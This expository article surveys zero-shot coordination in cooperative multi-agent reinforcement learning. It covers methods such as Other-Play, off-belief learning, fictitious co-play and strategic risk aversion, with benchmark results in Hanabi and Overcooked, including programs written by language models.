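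Similar gaps appeared in Level-Based Foraging, a game in which agents often have to lift food together. With two agents that could see the whole environment, independent Q-learning scored 0.994 out of 1 and MAPPO scored 0.984. But 53% of MAPPO's attempts to lift food failed, compared with 19% for independent Q-learning, which also collected food 16% faster.

Fewer blocked moves do not always mean better teamwork, because robots that do little rarely get in each other's way. In a simulated warehouse with four robots, those trained with MAPPO had only 0.16% of their forward moves blocked, against 2.27% for those trained with IPPO, but they made just 0.12 deliveries per episode, against 2.7. Papoudakis and colleagues found the opposite ranking in a small four-robot warehouse, where MAPPO earned more reward than IPPO, so this MAPPO team had probably failed to learn the task at all.

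## Playing with partners the team did not train with

Many cooperative agents will have to work with partners they did not train with, such as people or robots from another manufacturer. In the prediction game, scores roughly halved when two fixed-policy partners joined. Researchers use the term *zero-shot coordination* for the problem of getting separately trained agents to cooperate without practising together first.

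### Why the reward does not choose between conventions

Hu, Lerer and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a lever game in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020). Two strangers each pick one of ten levers at the same time. They earn 1.0 if both pick the same one of the first nine levers, 0.9 if both pick the tenth, and nothing if they pick different levers.

A pair that trains together can earn a joint reward of 1.0 with any of the nine levers, so its choice depends on accidents such as the networks' random starting weights. Two agents from separate runs will choose the same lever one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11. They would have earned 0.9 if both had picked the odd lever.

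Ordinary training also steers agents away from the odd lever. While both agents still choose at random, each of the other nine levers earns 0.1 on average, and the odd one earns 0.09. The odd lever is the better choice only if the partner picks it more than about 11% of the time.

The lever game assumes that the players have no shared labels for the levers. Two people might both pick the leftmost lever, but separately trained networks have no such common reference. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) formalises this assumption as the problem of choosing which learning algorithm to recommend to players of a random game without labels.

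### Scores with strangers in Hanabi and Overcooked

The problem also appears in Hanabi, a harder game. Players see their partner's cards but not their own, and they have to play cards of each colour in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum score of 25. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends one of a limited supply of tokens to point out all the partner's cards of one colour or rank.

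Agents trained with SAD, a strong self-play method, scored 23.97 with the partners they trained with and 2.52 with partners from other runs. One agent used a hint about a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", while its partner from another run took it to mean "play your second card".

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar gap in Overcooked. Self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves and much worse with a model that imitated human players. The researchers split about 16 human games per kitchen into two sets and built a model from each, one for testing agents and one for training them. Agents trained with the second model did much better with the first. With real people the pattern was the same but weaker.

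They explain why self-play is less risky in competitive games. If an agent expects a perfect opponent, the opponent's mistakes can only help it. In one example, the agent expects 3 points and gets 7. In a cooperative game, an agent that relies on a perfect partner does worse than expected when the partner makes a mistake. In the matching example, it expects 8 points and gets 1.

Even without clashing conventions, cross-play can be poor because an agent ends up in situations it never met in training, such as a kitchen with plates on the wrong counter. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) tested this by collecting states from games between separately trained agents and starting further training games from those states. Each agent still trained only with its own partner. The table gives average scores, with each soup worth 20 points.

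| Kitchen | Own partner | Separate runs | Own partner, wider starts | Separate runs, wider starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Two kitchens had no gap to begin with, and in Forced Coordination, starting from a wider range of states nearly closed it. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the original Overcooked mostly tests how well agents cope with unfamiliar states. This is less clear for Coordination Ring, where the gap only shrank from 118 to 71. The experiment is more useful for diagnosing the gap than for closing it, because the extra states came from games with the same agents that the learner would later meet.

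### Other-Play: shuffling what is arbitrary

Other-Play changes self-play so that agents cannot rely on arbitrary labels.

1. The designer lists the game's symmetries, which are the relabellings that leave the game unchanged. In Hanabi, any reshuffling of the five colours is a symmetry.
2. At the start of each training game, the algorithm draws a random relabelling for each agent. What one agent sees as red may be blue to the other.
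3. The agents then learn from the joint reward as usual.

In the lever game, the relabelling shuffles the nine equal levers, so an agent that picks one of them matches its partner one time in nine, even in training. The odd lever therefore has the highest expected reward, and Hu and colleagues found that Other-Play agents settled on it. The method does not guarantee this, because an agent that rarely picks the odd lever early in training still does slightly better with the others.

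In Hanabi, adding an extra training task to SAD improved cross-play more than adding Other-Play did. Other-Play raised the cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32, while the extra task, in which agents predicted whether each of their cards was playable, raised it to 17.65. Adding both raised it to 22.07.

The researchers also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a strong self-play agent. People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and lost all their lives in 45% of games, compared with 9.15 points and 85% with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with partners from other runs that differed only in their random seed. Good cross-play between runs of one method is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent will play with people.

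Other-Play removes only the conventions that depend on a symmetry. Agents can still agree that a hint of any colour means "play your fifth card", because reshuffling the colours does not change this rule.

### Off-belief learning: ignoring what a partner might have meant

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, go further and stop agents from reading hidden meanings into their partners' actions.

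1. The designer fixes a starting policy, usually one that acts at random.
2. The agent learns to act as if that policy had produced every action so far, while assuming that everyone will follow the new policy from now on.
3. To do this in a large game, a network estimates what the hidden cards could be if earlier actions had been random. The algorithm samples one possible hand, plays a few moves forward in the simulator, and learns from the result.
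4. The new policy can then replace the random one as the starting policy for another level of training.

In a small game that illustrates the effect, Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog. She can turn a light on or off, accept a reward of −5 to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet too, or end the game for a reward of 1. Bob can then guess which animal it is, for a reward of 10 if he is right and −10 if he is wrong, or decline to guess for a reward of 0.5.

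Self-play agents use the light as a code and earn 10. About half the runs adopt one code and the rest adopt its opposite, so agents paired from separate runs earn either 10 or −10 and average about 0.

Under off-belief learning, Bob treats the light as if Alice had set it at random. A guess would then average 0, so he declines to guess and the team earns only 0.5. If Alice removes the barrier, Bob sees the pet whatever he believes about her, and the team earns 5, which is 10 for the correct guess minus 5 for removing the barrier. Every training run reaches this solution, so agents from different runs also earn 5 together. An agent that also expected Bob's *future* actions to be random would end the game for 1 instead of removing the barrier, because a random Bob would not use the information.

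The next table gives Hanabi scores. The last column pairs the agents with a bot that imitates human players.

| Training | Own partner | Separate runs | Human-imitating bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD (self-play) | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

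Level 1 shows how well a team can do without conventions, using only what hints literally reveal. Level 2 agents can infer that a partner who avoids an apparently good move probably knows something they don't, because level 1 partners choose sensible moves. The higher levels thus bring back inference from partners' actions, but in a form that is the same across training runs.

Hu and colleagues prove that if players take turns, a given starting policy leads to the same result whatever the random seed. If they act simultaneously, the designer has to put their moves in an artificial order, and that order can affect the result. The method still does not solve the lever game. The second player assumes that the first chose at random, so the nine levers look slightly better than the odd one, and the pair ends up with 0.11.

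### Training with varied partners

A different approach is to expose the agent to many conventions in training so that it learns to follow whichever one its partner uses. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) call their version *fictitious co-play* in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*.

1. They train 32 pairs of agents separately by self-play, so that different pairs can arrive at different conventions.
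2. They save three copies of each: one before training, one when it reaches half its final score, and one at the end. The earlier copies stand in for less skilled partners.
3. They freeze all the copies and train a new agent to do as well as possible with partners drawn from this pool.

Since the partners are frozen, the new agent has to adapt to them. For example, an agent playing a cook learns to step left or right when it meets another cook in a corridor, depending on which way the other is going.

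Including unskilled copies in the pool greatly improved results in Overcooked. The full method averaged 10.6 deliveries per game with a model of a human player, compared with 4.7 when the pool contained only fully trained partners. With an untrained partner, it averaged 8.6, compared with 1.0.

In a study with 114 people, teams of a person and a fictitious co-play agent delivered more soups than teams of a person and any other agent, including one trained on human data. People also preferred the fictitious co-play agent as a partner. It moved more often than the other agents in most kitchens and used both cooking pots about equally, as people do, while the others strongly favoured one pot.

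The pool of training partners has to include something like the partner the agent will meet. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where onion soup is the efficient choice, so every self-play partner makes it. A person who dislikes onions may want to cook tomato soup, and the fictitious co-play agent interferes. Adding more partners trained on the same reward would not help, since that reward gives them no reason to choose tomatoes.

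### Training in varied environments

In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) vary the task during training and keep a single partner. In their simplest test, two agents start on opposite sides of a grid and earn a reward while they stand on different green squares. In a fixed grid, a self-play pair can learn "red goes up, blue goes down", which fails with a partner that learned the reverse. Fictitious co-play agents did better with new partners but failed when the squares moved.

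If the starting positions and green squares change in every game, a rule tied to particular squares stops working, so the agents need one that applies to any layout. Agents trained this way scored 0.931 with new partners on a grid they had not trained on. A perfect partner would score 0.955.

The researchers then built a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ different Overcooked kitchens and trained each method for 3 billion steps. With human partners, the agents trained across kitchens outscored those trained with a population of partners. People also rated them as more cooperative than agents trained by any other method tested. This suggests that agents trained on one kitchen learn habits specific to it, while agents trained on many learn something closer to general norms, such as keeping out of a partner's way. But varying the layout cannot remove every arbitrary choice. A code such as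 "light on means cat" works as well as its opposite in any layout, so self-play could still settle on either one.

### Private effort and the partner who stops working

The remedies so far assume that partners want the same thing and differ only in how they pursue it. In *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026) study agents that share a reward but are each penalised for their own effort. In their two-player example, both players earn 1 if at least one contributes, and each contributor loses 0.4.

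If one player is sure to contribute, the other does best by doing nothing. The contributor then earns 0.6 and the other player earns 1. The contributor would earn 0 by stopping, so neither gains by changing. Training tends to settle on such an arrangement, but which player contributes is arbitrary.

Problems arise when players from separate runs are paired. Suppose that only the first player learns to work in half the runs, and only the second in the other half. In a mixed pair, exactly one player works half the time, both work a quarter of the time, and neither works a quarter of the time. Their combined reward averages 1.1, slightly less than the 1.2 they would earn if both always worked. A fully joint reward would not prevent this, because the team's total is highest, at 1.6, when exactly one player works, and as in the lever game, the reward does not determine which one.

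*Strategic risk aversion* makes each agent prepare for a partner that does worse than expected. The agent values a policy by its reward against an imagined adversary in the partner's place. The adversary tries to lower the reward but pays a penalty for behaving differently from the real partner. A parameter τ sets how cautious the agent is, with higher values making the penalty smaller. If u is the agent's reward and the average runs over the partner's usual behaviour, the cautious value works out as

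−(1/τ) ln E[ e^(−τu) ].

Suppose the partner contributes 90% of the time. Without risk aversion, free-riding is worth 0.9, more than the 0.6 from contributing. With risk aversion τ at 1, free-riding is worth 0.84. With τ at 10, it is worth only 0.23, because the 10% chance that nobody works largely determines its value. Contributing still earns a guaranteed 0.6, so the cautious agent contributes. Qu and colleagues prove that, in two-player games of this symmetric type, enough risk aversion rules out any equilibrium in which the players' efforts differ by more than a chosen amount.

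The training method SRPO adds an adversary network for each agent to IPPO. It was tested in a simplified Overcooked where the team earned 1 for picking up an onion and 10 for putting it in the pot, while each cook lost 0.2 for every move and 2 for a collision. In all 30 runs, IPPO left one cook standing still while the other worked. When idle cooks from two different runs were paired, they got little done. With SRPO at τ = 10, both cooks contributed, and they did about as well with partners they had not trained with as with their own.

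In a game of tag, SRPO lost a little reward with the partners it trained with but gained much more with new ones. The paper describes a purely shared reward for tag, so the idle chasers trained with IPPO are closer to lazy agents than to free-riders. In a warehouse, policies trained with four robots kept making deliveries when ten robots used them, while IPPO's robots collided more and more often.

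SRPO also helped language models debate school mathematics problems. Pairs of separately trained models of different sizes had to reach the correct answer together, and SRPO raised their accuracy in all six pairings, by 1.7 to 13.8 percentage points. When exactly one model was right after the first round, SRPO made it more likely that both ended up right and less likely that both ended up wrong. Effort carried no obvious penalty in this test, so the gain probably came from models learning not to trust a partner too readily.

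### When agents learn to model their partners

An agent can adapt to an unfamiliar partner more easily if it remembers what that partner has done. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) asked whether agents form such a record without special training for it. They trained an agent with memory to play Overcooked with partners that prepared ingredients and served soup, and were fast or slow at each. The agent could choose which job its partner did.

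The researchers then tested whether a linear classifier could read each partner's speeds from the agent's internal memory. The classifier did no better than chance at the start of a game, but its accuracy rose as the agent watched its partner work. The agent also gave partners more of the work they were fast at. When the researchers replaced the partner halfway through a game with one that had the opposite strengths, soup production recovered after the switch.

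Agents trained with the same variety of partners, but without control over the partner's job, stored much less about partners' speeds, even less than agents trained with only one partner. A plausible explanation is that knowing a partner is slow at serving is of little use to an agent that cannot give it a different job. This agrees with the prediction game, where agents learned to track their partners only when no fixed convention would work.

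This result is hard to apply to most teams, where an agent cannot directly control a partner's job and can influence others only through its own actions. Another of their experiments removed this control and also hid the partner and most of the kitchen from the agent. Agents with memory that had trained with varied partners delivered 9.43 soups per game, compared with 5.8 for those trained with one partner and 1.08 for those without memory. Training with varied partners still helped, but we cannot tell from soup counts alone whether the agents had a model of their partners.

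### What each remedy asks of the designer

All these remedies replace practice with the actual partner by something that the designer knows beforehand.

| Remedy | What the designer has to know or supply | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | The game's symmetries | Conventions that survive the relabelling |
| Off-belief learning | A simulator that can start from imagined states, and an order of moves | Choices between equally good actions made at the same moment |
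| Fictitious co-play | A pool of partners that resembles the real ones | Partners with preferences that the pool lacks |
| Varied environments | A generator of many solvable versions of the task | Codes that work equally well in every version |
| Strategic risk aversion | How much caution to build in | Lost reward if agents are too cautious |

Gessler and colleagues designed the OvercookedV2 kitchens to be hard for methods like these. Cooks see only nearby squares, and often only one of them can see which recipe to make. In the "grounded" kitchens, that cook can give up some reward to press a button that shows its partner the recipe. The "test-time" kitchens have no such button, so the cooks have to work out a code during the game from whether their deliveries succeed. No fixed policy can solve these kitchens, because they require a new agreement with each partner. In the "demo" kitchens,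 a cook has to infer the recipe from the ingredients its partner puts in the pot.

### Results in 2026

The best recent results come from a different approach, in which language models write programs to play the game. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave language models a written description of a game and two hours to write a program that plays it. The model could test drafts only by pairing a program with itself, but was told to write one that would do well with partners written independently in other runs. Each run started afresh with differently worded instructions. The finished programs acted on their own player's observations and memory, without further calls to the language model.

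The table gives average scores in OvercookedV2. The second and third columns show scores for neural agents trained by self-play. The fourth shows the best cross-play score among the four methods that Gessler and colleagues tested: self-play, self-play with wider starts, Other-Play and fictitious co-play. Wrong deliveries lose points, so scores can be negative.

| Kitchen | Self-play, own partner | Self-play, separate runs | Best earlier method, separate runs | GPT-6 Astra's programs, separate runs | Claude Fable 5.1's programs, separate runs |
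|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo, simple | 172 | 36 | 112 | 191 | 196 |
| Demo, wide | 195 | 40 | 62 | 211 | 203 |
| Grounded, simple | 154 | −55 | 46 | 137 | 134 |
| Grounded, ring | 164 | −12 | 6 | 150 | 130 |
| Test-time, simple | 145 | −81 | 6 | 155 | 172 |
| Test-time, wide | 194 | −30 | 23 | 177 | 218 |

In four of the six kitchens, Fable's programs did better with unfamiliar partners than the self-play agents did with the partners they trained with. The exceptions were the two grounded kitchens, where unfamiliar partners probably have to give up reward to use the button, as Alice did for the barrier, while partners who trained together can use a code without losing reward.

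When Chirra and colleagues told the models to maximise the score with their own partner, rather than to work with strangers, the more capable models scored higher but had a larger gap between their scores with partners and with strangers. Greater ability therefore made models better at exploiting private conventions when the objective did not discourage it. When told to work with strangers, one model created its own varied partners by writing alternative players to test its draft against.

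Separate runs of one language model are not fully independent, since they share its original training. Programs written by different companies' models also worked well together, which weakens this concern, but those models were trained on much of the same text. The models were probably not recalling solutions, since GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchens or describe their difficulties, and the models also did well in two newly designed kitchens. Their common background may still help them expect the same things of a partner, just as people draw on shared knowledge when they cooperate with strangers.

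Hanabi tests a partner's conventions more directly. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) supplies bots that imitate people, built from a large collection of human games. Chirra and colleagues used these bots and another, Will-Hanabi, which follows conventions written by human players.

| Agent | Own partner | Separate runs | Bots trained on human games | Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
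| IPPO | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| IPPO with a strong bonus for random actions | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1's programs | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| The same, given the written conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Neural agent guided by GPT-6 Astra's program | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

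The second row shows a limit of cross-play as a measure. Training with a strong bonus for random actions nearly eliminated the gap between runs, yet these agents did worse with the human-trained bots than plain IPPO did. They had all learned the same convention, but people don't use it.

The neural agent in the last row combines both approaches. It learned by self-play, with a small extra term that rewarded it for choosing the same action as a program written from the human conventions. The program determined which convention the agent used, and self-play taught the agent to use it well. The agent nearly matched the best agents when playing with its own partners, and did better than all of them when playing with either kind of bot.

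No people played in these 2026 Hanabi games. The human-imitating bots still need to be validated in direct play with people, their creators say. A bot that imitates average human moves may not react to an odd partner as a person would.
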